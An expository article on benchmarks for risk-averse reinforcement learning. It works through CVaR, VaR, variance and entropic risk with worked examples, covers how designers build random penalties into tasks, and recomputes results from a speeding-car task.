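# Benchmarks for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Random Rewards and Penalties

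## What a benchmark for risk-averse agents has to test

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Risk-averse agents give up some average reward to avoid rare, bad outcomes. A risk-averse trading program, for example, accepts a lower yield to avoid ruin. A benchmark is a fixed task or set of tasks on which researchers run competing methods and compare the scores. A benchmark for risk-averse agents needs random events that can harm the agent, which most well-known benchmarks lack. Researchers usually add them by making the reward itself random, so that the agent may receive a penalty, a gain or nothing.

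### Rewards, policies and returns

At each step the agent observes a state (for a simulated robot, the angles and speeds of its joints), chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. The environment then moves to a new state. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions; it can be deterministic, or it can itself involve a draw of chance. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the total reward of the episode, often with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

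G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

*Policy Learning under Uncertainty and Risk* (Luo, 2024) treats the reward as a random variable, rather than as a fixed function of state and action as some accounts do. The same action in the same state can therefore yield different rewards. The return is then random too, so each policy has a distribution of returns. Reinforcement learning ordinarily aims to maximise the average of that distribution, and a policy chosen only for its average is risk-neutral.

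Luo distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment and remains however much the agent learns, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little data and shrinks with experience. Random penalties are aleatoric because an agent can know their exact odds and still incur them.

### What the average hides

*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a very small example. One action always gives a reward of 5, and another gives 10 or 0 with equal probability. Both average 5, so a planner that stores only averages cannot distinguish them.

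A slightly larger example leaves room for arithmetic. Suppose that policy A and policy B each have ten equally likely returns:

- A: 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12
- B: −35, 14, 15, 15, 15, 15, 15, 15, 15, 16

A and B both average 10. B earns more than A ever does in nine episodes out of ten and loses 35 in the tenth. The usual risk measures for the two are as follows.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
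| Average | 10 | 10 |
| Variance | 1.2 | 225.2 |
| VaR, α = 0.25 | 9 | 15 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 8.6 | −5.4 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 8 | −35 |
| Entropic, β = 0.1 | 9.94 | −12.56 |

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, identifies B as risky here, but it counts returns above the mean the same way as returns below it. Reflecting B's returns about their mean gives 55, 6, seven 5s and a 4. The variance is still 225.2, although the worst episode now returns 4.

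Value at risk (VaR) is the return at the cutoff for the worst fraction α of episodes. With α = 0.25, this is the third-lowest return, which is 9 for A and 15 for B, so B is safer by this measure. The loss of 35 is below the cutoff, so VaR would be the same if the loss were 3,500. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, give this as their reason for not training on a single VaR.

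Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α. To compute it, sort the possible returns x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … with probabilities w₁, w₂, and so on. Let k be the first position at which the probabilities add up to at least α, and let c be the sum of the probabilities before that position. Then

α-CVaR = (1/α) · [w₁x₁ + … + wₖ₋₁xₖ₋₁ + (α − c) · xₖ]

For α = 0.25 and ten equally likely returns, the two lowest returns count in full and the third-lowest counts at half weight. Policy A gets (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.45) / 0.25 = 8.6, and Policy B gets (−3.5 + 1.4 + 0.75) / 0.25 = −5.4. At α = 1, the formula gives the plain average of all ten returns.

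A common shortcut is to average all returns at or below the VaR. This matches the formula when returns vary continuously, as Luo and Delage assume, but it can be badly wrong when many episodes end with the same return. Small grid tasks with a two- or three-valued random reward produce such ties. Nine of B's ten returns are at or below 15, and they average 9.3, so the shortcut gives 9.3 instead of the correct −5.4.

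The entropic risk measure, −(1/β) · ln E[exp(−βG)], has no cut-off. Here E is the average over episodes, and a larger β > 0 means more aversion. The exponential gives low returns disproportionate weight, and for small β the result is close to the average minus β/2 times the variance. The measure depends on the units of reward, so multiplying every reward by ten with β fixed makes the agent more cautious, but it does not change how CVaR ranks policies.

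CVaR ignores the better episodes, so an agent that maximises it has no incentive to do well in them. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) therefore uses a wider family of measures, which average over the whole return distribution with weights that never increase from the worst outcomes to the best. One example is a weighted mix of the average and CVaR. This weakness is also a reason to report the average return beside CVaR, since a policy can have a good CVaR while achieving very little.

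### Risk over the episode and risk at every step

All the figures above apply a measure once, to the whole episode's return. This is static risk. Dynamic risk applies the measure again at every step, from the last step backwards. With ρ for the measure, the two are:

- static: ρ(R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …)
- dynamic: ρ(R₀ + γ · ρ(R₁ + γ · ρ(R₂ + …)))

Static and dynamic CVaR can disagree about a simple choice. Suppose an episode has two steps, each with an equal chance of a penalty of 10 or no penalty, and no discounting. The total is 0 with probability ¼, −10 with probability ½ and −20 with probability ¼. Static 0.5-CVaR averages the worst half of these episodes, a quarter at −20 and a quarter at −10, which gives −15. Dynamic 0.5-CVaR works backward from the second step, valuing each step at −10, the worst half of its outcomes, which gives −20. If the alternative is a certain total of −17, a static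 agent rejects it and a dynamic agent accepts it.

The gap widens as the episode gets longer. Over ten such steps, the dynamic value is −100, the total when every draw goes wrong, which happens in one of 1,024 episodes. The static value is about −62. More generally, Moghimi and Ku point out that applying a fixed risk level at each step can produce overly conservative policies.

Static risk is easier to interpret but harder to optimise. The policy that best guards against the worst tenth of outcomes from the start of an episode may not be the one that best guards against the worst tenth from the middle, a mismatch known as time inconsistency. The best policy for static risk therefore generally has to depend on the reward already collected. Luo and Delage, like many others, settle for policies that depend only on the current state.

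Many methods have a distributional critic, a learned model that predicts the whole distribution of returns, and apply a risk measure to its prediction in each state. Moghimi and Ku, following earlier work by Lim and Malik, warn that this may optimise neither static nor dynamic risk.

Interpreting a benchmark result requires knowing whether the agent was trained to optimize the quantity in the results table. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that they plan with a dynamic CVaR and score with a static one. A disappointing score could then come from the mismatch as easily as from a poor planner.

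### Why the standard robot tasks fall short

A few simulated robots that run in the MuJoCo physics simulator, such as HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, have long been common benchmarks for continuous control algorithms. In their standard versions, the reward is a fixed function of what the robot does, and the current state and action fully determine the next state. Almost the only randomness is a small disturbance of the starting position.

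When the environment is deterministic and the starting position is fixed, a deterministic policy earns the same return in every episode. Its average return, VaR and CVaR at every α, and entropic value all equal that number. These measures therefore rank such policies in the same order, and the best risk-neutral policy is also the best risk-averse one. Perturbing the starting position makes the returns vary a little. A policy that randomises its actions makes them vary more, but an agent can remove this extra variation by no longer randomising, which doesn't show that it avoids danger in the environment.

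A robot can fall over in these tasks, but whether that counts as a risk depends on the definition. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) maps 72 papers from 2017 to 2022 and finds no general definition of risk. It proposes that a "domain risk" exists only where the same action in the same state can turn out better or worse. A hole in a deterministic world is therefore not a domain risk. It endangers an agent that is still exploring, but an experienced agent avoids it, whether risk-neutral or risk-averse.

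Scores on deterministic tasks can also be a poor guide to performance on stochastic ones. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) compared offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of recorded experience without acting in the environment. Implicit Q-learning did well on the deterministic benchmarks and very poorly on all the stochastic ones. This is one algorithm in one comparison, so it does not show that rankings reverse in general, but it is enough reason to test agents under randomness rather than rely on deterministic scores.

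The usual fix is to keep the physics unchanged and make the reward random in part of the state space. *Diffusion Policies for Risk-Averse Behavior Modeling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, follows Urpí and colleagues in giving three robots occasional large penalties.

### Cost limits and changing environments

Safety benchmarks and robustness benchmarks both reward behaviour that looks careful. Neither, in its usual form, measures risk aversion.

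*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety suite with eight simulated robot tasks that follows the earlier Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium. Each task gives a reward and a separate cost, such as one unit for every step above a speed limit. The agent must maximise expected reward while keeping the expected total cost under a threshold. In their experiments, the team averages over 128 test episodes and calls a policy safe if its cost per episode stays below 25.

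A test of risk aversion would have to distinguish a policy that incurs a cost of 20 in every episode from one that incurs nothing in nine episodes and 200 in the tenth. A limit on average cost doesn't distinguish them, because both average 20. Random penalties also differ from cost limits because they are subtracted from the reward, so a large enough gain can justify the risk, whereas no amount of reward makes up for exceeding a cost limit.

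The two subjects overlap when the limit applies to the tail of the cost. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this kind of limit and computes CVaR over the highest costs, since those are the worst outcomes. The second policy has a cost of 200 in the worst tenth of its episodes, so it fails a limit of 25 on that figure. Even this formulation uses only the average of the reward.

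Robustness suites address uncertainty about which environment the agent will face. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) gives each of six MuJoCo tasks a set of possible physical dynamics. A robust policy maximises average return under the least favourable dynamics in the set, so the criterion within any single environment is still an average.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is broader, with over sixty tasks and disturbances to the agent's observations, its actions or the environment, including shifts between training and testing. It can also add noise to the reward, but only to the reward the agent observes. The objective is still the expected sum of the rewards the environment actually gives. The noise therefore makes learning harder but isn't counted in the agent's return, so it doesn't test how the agent handles risk.

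Risk aversion and robustness are closely related mathematically. The α-CVaR is the lowest average return that can be reached by reweighting the outcomes without increasing any probability by more than a factor of 1/α. For policy B at α = 0.25, the returns −35 and 14 get a weight of 0.4 each and a return of 15 gets the remaining 0.2, which gives −5.4 again. In practice, the bad cases in a robustness suite come from a set of alternative environments that the designer chooses, while those in a risk benchmark come from chance within a single environment, whose fixed probabilities the agent can learn.

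### Separation

The central requirement for a risk benchmark is that the best risk-neutral policy and the best risk-averse policy behave differently in it. If they behave alike, an agent can score well while ignoring risk entirely.

Adding noise does not guarantee this. If every policy has to pass through the same random reward, the agent cannot avoid it. If the noise is avoidable but the averages are equal, as with A and B above, a risk-neutral agent has no preference and may pick the safe policy by accident. The choice is informative only if the safe policy has a lower average return. Adding 5 to every return of B raises its average to 15, against 10 for A, so a risk-neutral agent strictly prefers B. B's 0.25-CVaR is then −0.4, against 8.6 for A, so an agent that maximises 0.25-CVaR strictly prefers A.

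That preference depends on α. In this example the two CVaR values are equal at α = 0.47, and an agent with any higher α chooses B, as the risk-neutral agent does. Whether an environment separates risk-averse from risk-neutral agents therefore depends on the risk measure and risk level, and a benchmark is incomplete unless it specifies both.

Trinh and colleagues built their evaluation around this requirement. Each of their five tasks offers a safe option with a modest reward and a risky one with a high average but a poor lower tail. In one task, a betting game, aggressive wagers maximise expected growth but can end in bankruptcy. Planners that store only averages remained competitive on expected return but repeatedly chose the risky branches, as one would expect if the tasks separate risk-averse planners from risk-neutral ones.

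Risk aversion is harder to test with simulated robots. For *An Alternative to Variance* (2023), Luo and co-workers added noise to several MuJoCo tasks, but risk-neutral learning failed altogether in some of them, leaving no neutral policy for comparison. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) notes that some robots move forward more easily than backward, so a preference for one direction may have nothing to do with risk. Luo and Delage later dropped HalfCheetah and Ant from their tests because policies could earn high returns while wandering near the starting point, where cautious behaviour is hard to recognise. They call the design of suitable environments "a nontrivial research problem" and leave it outside their paper.

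Most teams have handled the problem by modifying tasks for their own papers. *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced three toy problems, one with risky rewards, one with risky transitions and one with both. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) uses altered versions of a maze, a cliff walk, a lunar lander and a pendulum. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) modifies Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant. HalfCheetah and Ant are the robots that Luo and Delage had set aside.

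Papers can therefore use the same name for different tasks. In the pendulum task, the 2024 mixture-policy paper reports how often the cart stays at positions below 0.04, while Luo and Delage start the noise at 0.01. Luo and Delage also caution that their results may differ from earlier ones because their training set-up differs, including in the number of episodes collected before each update.

No common suite for risk-averse agents, comparable to CRAX for safety or RRLS for robustness, appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026, though one could have gone largely unnoticed. In October 2026, Trinh and colleagues were still assembling their five tasks from separate sources, including a 2011 paper for the betting game and a 2022 paper by Greenberg and colleagues for a guarded maze. Several of the other teams have also adapted that maze, and it is probably the closest thing the field has to a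 shared test.

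## Writing the random reward: gains, penalties and outcomes of zero

Most random rewards in these benchmarks have the same structure. The designer keeps the ordinary reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, marks out a risky region, and adds a random amount X whenever the agent is in that region:

- inside the risky region: R = r(s, a) + X
- outside it: R = r(s, a)

The distribution of X determines what kind of caution the task can test. The formulas below are for X alone. If the ordinary reward r(s, a) is fixed, a designer only has to add it to the mean and the CVaR, and the variance stays the same. If the ordinary reward is random, adding its CVaR to that of X doesn't generally give the CVaR of the total, because the worst draws of the two rarely coincide.

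### A penalty that sometimes fires

In the simplest form, X is −c with probability p and zero otherwise. Then:

- mean: −pc
- variance: p(1 − p)c²
- α-CVaR: −c if p is at least α, and −pc/α if p is smaller than α

A penalty with probability below α fills only part of the worst α fraction of draws, and draws of zero fill the rest. The penalty then lowers the CVaR by 1/α times as much as it lowers the mean. With α = 0.1, such a penalty lowers the CVaR by 10 if it lowers the mean by 1. An agent that maximises 0.1-CVaR would give up as much as 10 to avoid a single such draw, while a risk-neutral agent would give up at most 1.

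The formula also exposes a blind spot. These three penalties all cost 1 on average:

| Probability p | Penalty c | Mean | Variance | 0.1-CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | −1 | 9 | −10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | −1 | 99 | −10 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | −1 | 999 | −10 |

An agent that maximises 0.1-CVaR has no reason to prefer the penalty of 10 to the penalty of 1,000. A benchmark meant to test whether agents avoid ruinous losses therefore needs a smaller α, ideally no larger than p.

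*RAMAC* (Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani, 2026) uses this form for simulated robots, with penalties that can occur only when the robot runs too fast or leans too far. *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* has a small grid with a trap. The penalty in the trap is about 2 in a quarter of cases and the ordinary 0.2 per step in the rest, so c = 1.8 and p = 0.25.

Because the penalty lowers the mean, the task separates risk-averse from risk-neutral agents only if the risky region offers a benefit worth more than pc per draw. A designer can cancel the effect on the mean by adding pc to every draw, so that X is +pc with probability 1 − p and −(1 − p)c with probability p. The noise then preserves the mean but still has a long tail of losses.

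### Noise with a mean of zero

The more common kind of mean-preserving noise is Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Its variance is σ², and its α-CVaR is −kσ, where k depends only on α. It is 1.27 for α = 0.25, 1.755 for α = 0.1 and 2.06 for α = 0.05. Uniform noise between −b and b has variance b²/3 and α-CVaR −(1 − α)b.

Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, use both kinds of zero reward in a "puddle world". The agent crosses a 12 × 12 grid, or a continuous square, to reach a goal worth 50. Ordinary states give a reward of 0, and states in a central region give a random reward that averages 0. Panda and colleagues note that a risk-neutral agent has no incentive to avoid the noise. It also has a reason to cross the region, because the way round is longer and they discount later rewards by 1% per step, so arriving ten steps later makes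 the goal worth about 10% less. In their runs on the grid, the risk-neutral policy went straight through the noisy region and the variance-penalised policies went round it.

Gaussian noise is easy to specify because σ is the only choice, but for the same reason it tests very little about the shape of the risk. When the whole return is Gaussian, its 0.1-CVaR is the mean minus 1.755 standard deviations, so at a given mean, less noise is better under every reasonable risk measure. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) points out that two earlier methods for optimising CVaR assume Gaussian returns, which reduces the problem to trading the mean against the standard deviation. A benchmark with only Gaussian noise satisfies that assumption, so it cannot show how these methods perform when returns are not Gaussian.

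The error can be large in either direction. The penalty of 100 with probability 0.01 has a standard deviation of 9.95. The Gaussian formula gives a 0.1-CVaR of −18.5, but the true value is −10. For α = 0.01, the formula gives −27.5, but the true value is −100.

### A gain, a loss or nothing

A random reward with three outcomes lets the designer control the gain and the loss separately. Let X be a gain g with probability p, a loss l with probability q, and zero (the null outcome) with the remaining probability 1 − p − q.

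The mean is the sum of each outcome times its probability:

p · g + q · (−l) + (1 − p − q) · 0 = pg − ql

The variance is pg² + ql² − (pg − ql)².

For the CVaR, sort the outcomes from worst to best, −l, 0, g, and fill the worst fraction α in that order.

- If q is at least α, losses fill the whole fraction, and the CVaR is −l.
- If q is smaller than α and α is at most 1 − p, losses contribute probability q and null outcomes contribute the remaining α − q. The CVaR is (1/α) · [q · (−l) + (α − q) · 0] = −ql/α.
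- If q is smaller than α and α is larger than 1 − p, all the losses and null outcomes fit, and gains fill what is left. The CVaR is (1/α) · [−ql + (α − 1 + p) · g], which equals the mean at α = 1.

Suppose the reward is a gain of 4 with probability 0.1, a loss of 20 with probability 0.01, and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the 0.1-CVaR is −0.2/0.1 = −2. A risk-neutral agent prefers this draw to a certain reward of 0, but an agent that maximises 0.1-CVaR refuses it.

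The gain g does not appear in −ql/α, so raising it from 4 to 40 lifts the mean from 0.2 to 3.8 but leaves the 0.1-CVaR at −2. The designer can therefore use g to set how attractive the region is, and q and l to set how dangerous it is.

That independence comes from the null outcome. If every draw that is not a loss pays the gain of 4, the worst tenth of draws includes many gains as well as the losses, and the 0.1-CVaR is (−0.2 + 0.09 · 4)/0.1 = 1.6. The loss is as large and as likely as before, but an agent that maximises 0.1-CVaR now accepts the draw, so the task no longer distinguishes it from a risk-neutral agent.

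The null outcome also affects learning, because most samples look harmless. In the example, 89 draws in 100 yield nothing, 10 yield a gain and one yields a loss. After 100 draws, an agent has a 37% chance of never having seen the loss. If it hasn't, the region looks safe and worth about 0.4 per draw, twice its true average. An agent that enters the region may therefore be indifferent to the loss or unaware of it, and a benchmark has to allow enough experience to rule out that it is unaware.

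Several published tasks combine a gain and a loss with no outcome of zero. In *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, the agent chooses between two equally distant goals. One gives a reward of about 0.3, and the other gives about +1 with probability 0.75 and about −1 with probability 0.25, for an average of 0.5. If we ignore a little extra noise, the risky goal has a 0.1-CVaR of −1, and the safe goal has the higher CVaR for any α below about 0.71.

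*Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the random reward depend on the agent's movement through a grid of four rooms. The agent slips in a random direction on 20% of its moves. In certain states, moving in the intended direction gives a small gain and slipping gives a large loss, with a slightly positive average. For the average to be positive at this slip rate, the loss has to be less than four times the gain. More generally, if a gain g has probability p and a loss l has probability q, the average is positive only if l/g is below p/q, so a much larger loss has to be much rarer than the gain.

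Rare losses can also keep a risk-neutral agent from settling on the action with the higher average reward. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures* (2023) describes a seven-state random walk whose rewards are usually positive but have a heavy tail of losses. The risk-neutral agent kept switching between the two actions, while the four risk-averse versions chose the one with the lower average reward. A likely reason for the switching is that a few large losses kept shifting the agent's estimate of the average.

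### Dislike of variance and dislike of losses

An agent may avoid a noisy region because returns there vary or because some of them are low. These two motives are indistinguishable when the noise X is symmetric, meaning that X and −X have the same distribution.

Like the variance, the semi-variance averages squared distances from the mean, but it counts only outcomes below the mean. *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* (2024) recounts that Markowitz introduced it to portfolio selection as an alternative to variance. For a symmetric distribution, the semi-variance is half the variance, so if all returns are symmetric, an agent that subtracts λ times the variance from its average return makes the same choices as one that subtracts 2λ times the semi-variance.

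A mirrored pair of draws does tell the motives apart:

- Rare loss: −9 with probability 0.1, +1 otherwise
- Rare gain: +9 with probability 0.1, −1 otherwise

The rare loss is the earlier penalty with c = 10 and p = 0.1, with its average of 1 added back. The rare gain is the rare loss with the sign reversed.

| Measure | Rare loss | Rare gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 9 | 9 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 1.8 | 1.8 |
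| Gini deviation | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Semi-variance | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1-CVaR | −9 | −1 |
| Entropic, β = 0.1 | −0.59 | −0.35 |

The Gini deviation, half the average distance between two independent draws, is one of nine measures of variability that Luo and colleagues compare. Six of the nine give the same value for a distribution and its mirror image: variance, standard deviation, Gini deviation, mean absolute deviation from the mean, mean absolute deviation from the median, and the range between two quantiles. The other three are semi-variance, its square root and CVaR deviation, which is the mean minus the CVaR. In their experiments, agents trained with Gini deviation and agents trained with CVaR deviation both learned risk-averse policies with high returns across different tasks. The mirrored pair shows how much the two measures can differ, so similar results on a benchmark don't imply that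 the agents would behave alike when losses and gains are lopsided.

Two choices are enough to turn the pair into a test. The first is between the rare loss with a bonus of 0.5 and the plain rare gain. A variance-averse agent takes the rare loss, which has the same variance and a higher mean. An agent that maximises 0.1-CVaR takes the rare gain, whose 0.1-CVaR is −1 rather than −8.5. A risk-neutral agent also takes the rare loss, so the test needs a second choice, between the rare gain with a bonus of 0.5 and a certain 0. The risk-neutral agent takes the rare gain. The CVaR agent takes the certain 0, and so does the variance-averse agent if it subtracts more than about 0.056 times the variance from the mean.

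Aversion to variance can be appropriate. Panda and colleagues argue that variance remains the preferred measure in manufacturing, where engineers want a consistent process. In a task about accidents or ruin, however, an agent that avoids variance can learn the wrong behavior, turning down a rare windfall as readily as it avoids a rare disaster.

### The RAMAC bandit

Fukazawa and colleagues illustrate their method on a bandit, a task with a single decision. The action is a point in a square. Points near the centre give a reward of about 5. Points on a ring around it give about 9, but with probability 0.05 a "trap penalty" of −40 applies. Both ordinary rewards have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The agent learns offline from 10,000 recorded draws, 80% of them on the ring, so the data include about 400 trap penalties.

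The description is slightly unclear about whether the −40 is added to the 9 or replaces it. Addition is more likely, since penalties are added in the same paper's robot tasks, and it makes a trapped draw worth about −31. The mean of the ring is then 9 − 0.05 · 40 = 7. Half of the worst tenth of draws are trapped draws, averaging −31, and the other half are the lowest ordinary draws, averaging about 8.4, so the 0.1-CVaR is (−31 + 8.4)/2 = −11.3.

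| | Ring, penalty added | Ring, penalty replaces reward | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 6.55 | 5 |
| 0.1-CVaR | −11.3 | −15.8 | 4.5 |

On both readings of the bandit, a risk-neutral agent prefers the ring, while an agent that maximises 0.1-CVaR prefers the centre. If the penalty is added, a CVaR agent prefers the centre for any α below about 0.5. An agent that maximises VaR at α = 0.1 would choose the ring. Only 5% of draws hit the trap, so the 10th percentile is an ordinary reward of about 8.5.

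The bandit does not separate dislike of variance from dislike of losses. The reward's variance is about 76 on the ring and 0.09 at the centre, so an agent that subtracts more than about 0.03 times the variance from the mean reward goes to the centre, as a loss-averse agent does.

In the experiment, the risk-neutral methods still assigned much of their probability to actions on the ring. The diffusion version of RAMAC, which can represent several separate clusters of actions, ended with most of its probability near the safe centre. Some earlier risk-averse methods, which adjust a copy of the recorded behaviour towards better outcomes, chose many actions in the gap between the ring and the centre, where the agent has almost no data.

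If the recorded actions are spread evenly around the ring, their average is at the centre, so a crude imitator that outputs this average reaches the safe spot without using the rewards. Fukazawa and colleagues have evidence that their method does not work this way. With almost no weight on the CVaR term, their policy reproduced both the ring and the centre, and the ring thinned out only as they increased the weight. Anyone reusing the bandit could remove the problem by moving the safe spot away from the centre.

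### One draw per step or one per episode

If the environment draws X once, at the end of the episode, the formulas for X also describe the return, apart from discounting and any other rewards. The choice between two goals in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* works this way. If the environment draws X at every step, an agent that spends n steps in the risky region collects the sum of n draws. If the draws are independent and undiscounted, this sum has n times the mean and variance of X and √n times its standard deviation. The chance of at least one loss also grows with n.

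Adding up many draws makes the asymmetry of a single draw harder to see. For one draw from the mirrored pair, the 0.1-CVaR was −9 for the rare loss and −1 for the rare gain. After 100 draws, both totals have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 30, and the 0.1-CVaR is about −55 for the rare loss and −49 for the rare gain, compared with −53 for Gaussian noise with the same variance. An episode of 100 draws contains about ten of the rare losses (or gains), which is enough for them to average out. Much more of the asymmetry remains if an episode contains one loss or fewer on average. A designer who wants to test dislike of losses should therefore use a few large draws rather than many small ones.

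Drawing the reward at every step also makes the agent's exposure to risk depend on its speed. An agent that runs through the region collects fewer draws than one that walks, so it can lower its risk without going round. Drawing once per visit removes this effect. However, if the environment fixes the outcome at the start of the episode and keeps applying it, the agent can enter, see whether it receives a penalty, and leave. Drawing the reward when the agent leaves the region, or at the end of the episode, prevents this.

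Some methods penalise the variance of individual rewards rather than the variance of the return. *An Alternative to Variance* cites a result that the per-step variance, put on the same scale, is an upper bound on the variance of the return, but this bound can be loose. In the puddle world, an agent that avoids the noise receives 0 at every step and then 50 at the goal, so its individual rewards vary a lot even if every episode yields the same total. A comparison should therefore measure the return, whichever variance each method uses in training.

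In offline learning, the designer draws the noise once and stores it in the data, so the learner never gets a fresh draw. Fukazawa and colleagues rewrite the recorded rewards for their robot tasks in this way, then apply the same random penalties when they test the policy. If 400 records fall in the risky region and p = 0.05, the data will contain 20 penalties on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. The penalty rate in the data could easily be 4% or 6%, so a fair comparison gives every method the same stored draws.

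### Noise everywhere or only in a region

Noise that is present in every state does not change the ranking of policies in a deterministic task with fixed-length episodes, because the agent cannot avoid it. If an episode can end early, such noise affects the ranking, often undesirably. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it stays upright, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10, and the episode lasts at most 200 steps. Staying upright for all 200 steps has a 0.1-CVaR of 200 − 1.755 · 10 · √200, or about −48, while falling over after one step has a 0.1-CVaR of about −17. The best policy by this measure is to fall over at once. An agent that learns this policy is working correctly, because the designer's reward makes staying upright risky.

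For these reasons, most designers confine the noise to a region that the agent can avoid. The agent must then be able to tell where that region is. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* adds Gaussian noise to the reward when a robot passes a certain position, so it includes the robot's position in the observations. It also rewards speed equally in either direction, so the robot can move away from the noisy region without giving up reward. Because the noise has a mean of zero, it doesn't change the expected reward, and a risk-neutral robot may still avoid it by chance.

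A region can also be defined by behaviour, such as running above a certain speed. Fukazawa and colleagues do not tell the agent when it is in danger, so it has to infer the threshold from the penalties. The agent cannot avoid such a region by turning round, and being cautious means running more slowly, which earns less reward.

When a high-variance region has a known boundary, researchers can check directly whether the agent avoids it. This is partly why Panda and colleagues chose the puddle world over the MuJoCo robots. They mapped how often each policy visited each square of the grid, and found that the risk-neutral policy crossed the noisy block, while the two new variance-penalised methods almost never entered it.

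## Setting the odds so that caution pays: the speeding car

A random penalty tests for caution only within a certain range of odds. If the penalty is too mild, both risk-averse and risk-neutral agents accept the risk, and if it is too severe, both avoid it. In a small driving task, the physics is simple enough to work out this range by hand. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) introduced the task, along with three robot tasks in which crossing a threshold also exposes the agent to an occasional large penalty. Fukazawa and colleagues still used that design for their robots in 2026.

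### The car and its reward

A car starts at rest at position 0 on a straight line and has to reach position 2.5. At each step the agent observes the position x and the speed v, and chooses an acceleration a between −1 and 1. A step lasts 0.1 units of time, so the next position and speed are

- x′ = x + 0.1v + 0.005a
- v′ = v + 0.1a

Nothing in the motion is random. The reward at each step is

R = −10 + 370 · [goal reached] − 25 · [v > 1] · B

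Each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. B is drawn afresh at every step and equals 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. Losing 10 per step gives the agent a reason to hurry, and the penalty of 25 represents a crash or a speeding fine. An episode ends at the goal or after 400 steps. A car that never moves receives a total of −4,000, so staying still is not a safe strategy.

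### What three agents did

Armengol Urpí and colleagues trained three agents on the car. Their own method, RAAC (Risk-Averse Actor-Critic), combines a distributional critic with a second network, the actor, which chooses the actions and learns to maximise the critic's estimate of 0.1-CVaR. The risk-neutral agent, D4PG, has the same kind of critic, but its actor learns to maximise the average return, so the two agents differ mainly in their objective.

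The third agent, WCPG, comes from *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), by Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov. It also maximised 0.1-CVaR, but its critic predicts only the mean and variance of the return and computes the CVaR as if the return were Gaussian.

All three agents learned by driving the car rather than from recorded data. The results below are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations across runs in brackets.

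| Agent | Mean return | 0.1-CVaR | Steps above speed 1 | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAC | 48.0 (8.3) | 48.0 (8.3) | 0 | 33 |
| WCPG | 79.8 (1.3) | 15.8 (3.3) | 13 | 24 |
| D4PG | 79.8 (2.0) | 15.6 (4.4) | 13 | 24 |

RAAC levelled off below the speed limit and never risked a penalty, so its mean and CVaR are equal. D4PG and WCPG both accelerated as hard as they could all the way, although WCPG's objective was risk-averse. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an earlier workshop version of the paper, notes that the two followed the same trajectory.

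### Recomputing the table

These figures are hand calculations from the published formulas, not published results. At full throttle, the car's speed after t steps is 0.1t and its position is 0.005t². It is at 2.42 after 22 steps and at 2.645 after 23, so it passes the goal on step 23. It starts 12 of the 23 steps at a speed above 1.

The published table has 24 steps and 13 risky ones, presumably because it also counts the final state, in which the car no longer acts. The returns fit the smaller counts. With 23 steps and 12 draws, the return is

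370 − 230 − 25N = 140 − 25N

where N, the number of penalties, follows a binomial distribution with 12 draws at probability 0.2. Its mean is 2.4, so the mean return is 80, against a published 79.8. Counting 24 steps and 13 draws would give 65.

For the 0.1-CVaR, fill the worst tenth of episodes starting from the largest number of penalties:

| Penalties | Return | Probability | Share that falls in the worst tenth |
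|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | −60 or less | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 7 | −35 | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| 6 | −10 | 1.55% | 1.55% |
| 5 | 15 | 5.32% | 5.32% |
| 4 | 40 | 13.29% | 2.74% |

The worst tenth averages 4.97 penalties, so the CVaR is 140 − 25 · 4.97, or about 15.9. The published values are 15.8 and 15.6.

Armengol Urpí and colleagues write that D4PG ignores "low probability penalties". A penalty is unlikely at any single step, but a speeding car receives at least one in 93% of drives. The car therefore tests whether an agent tolerates penalties that vary in total, and gives little evidence of how it would treat a rare disaster.

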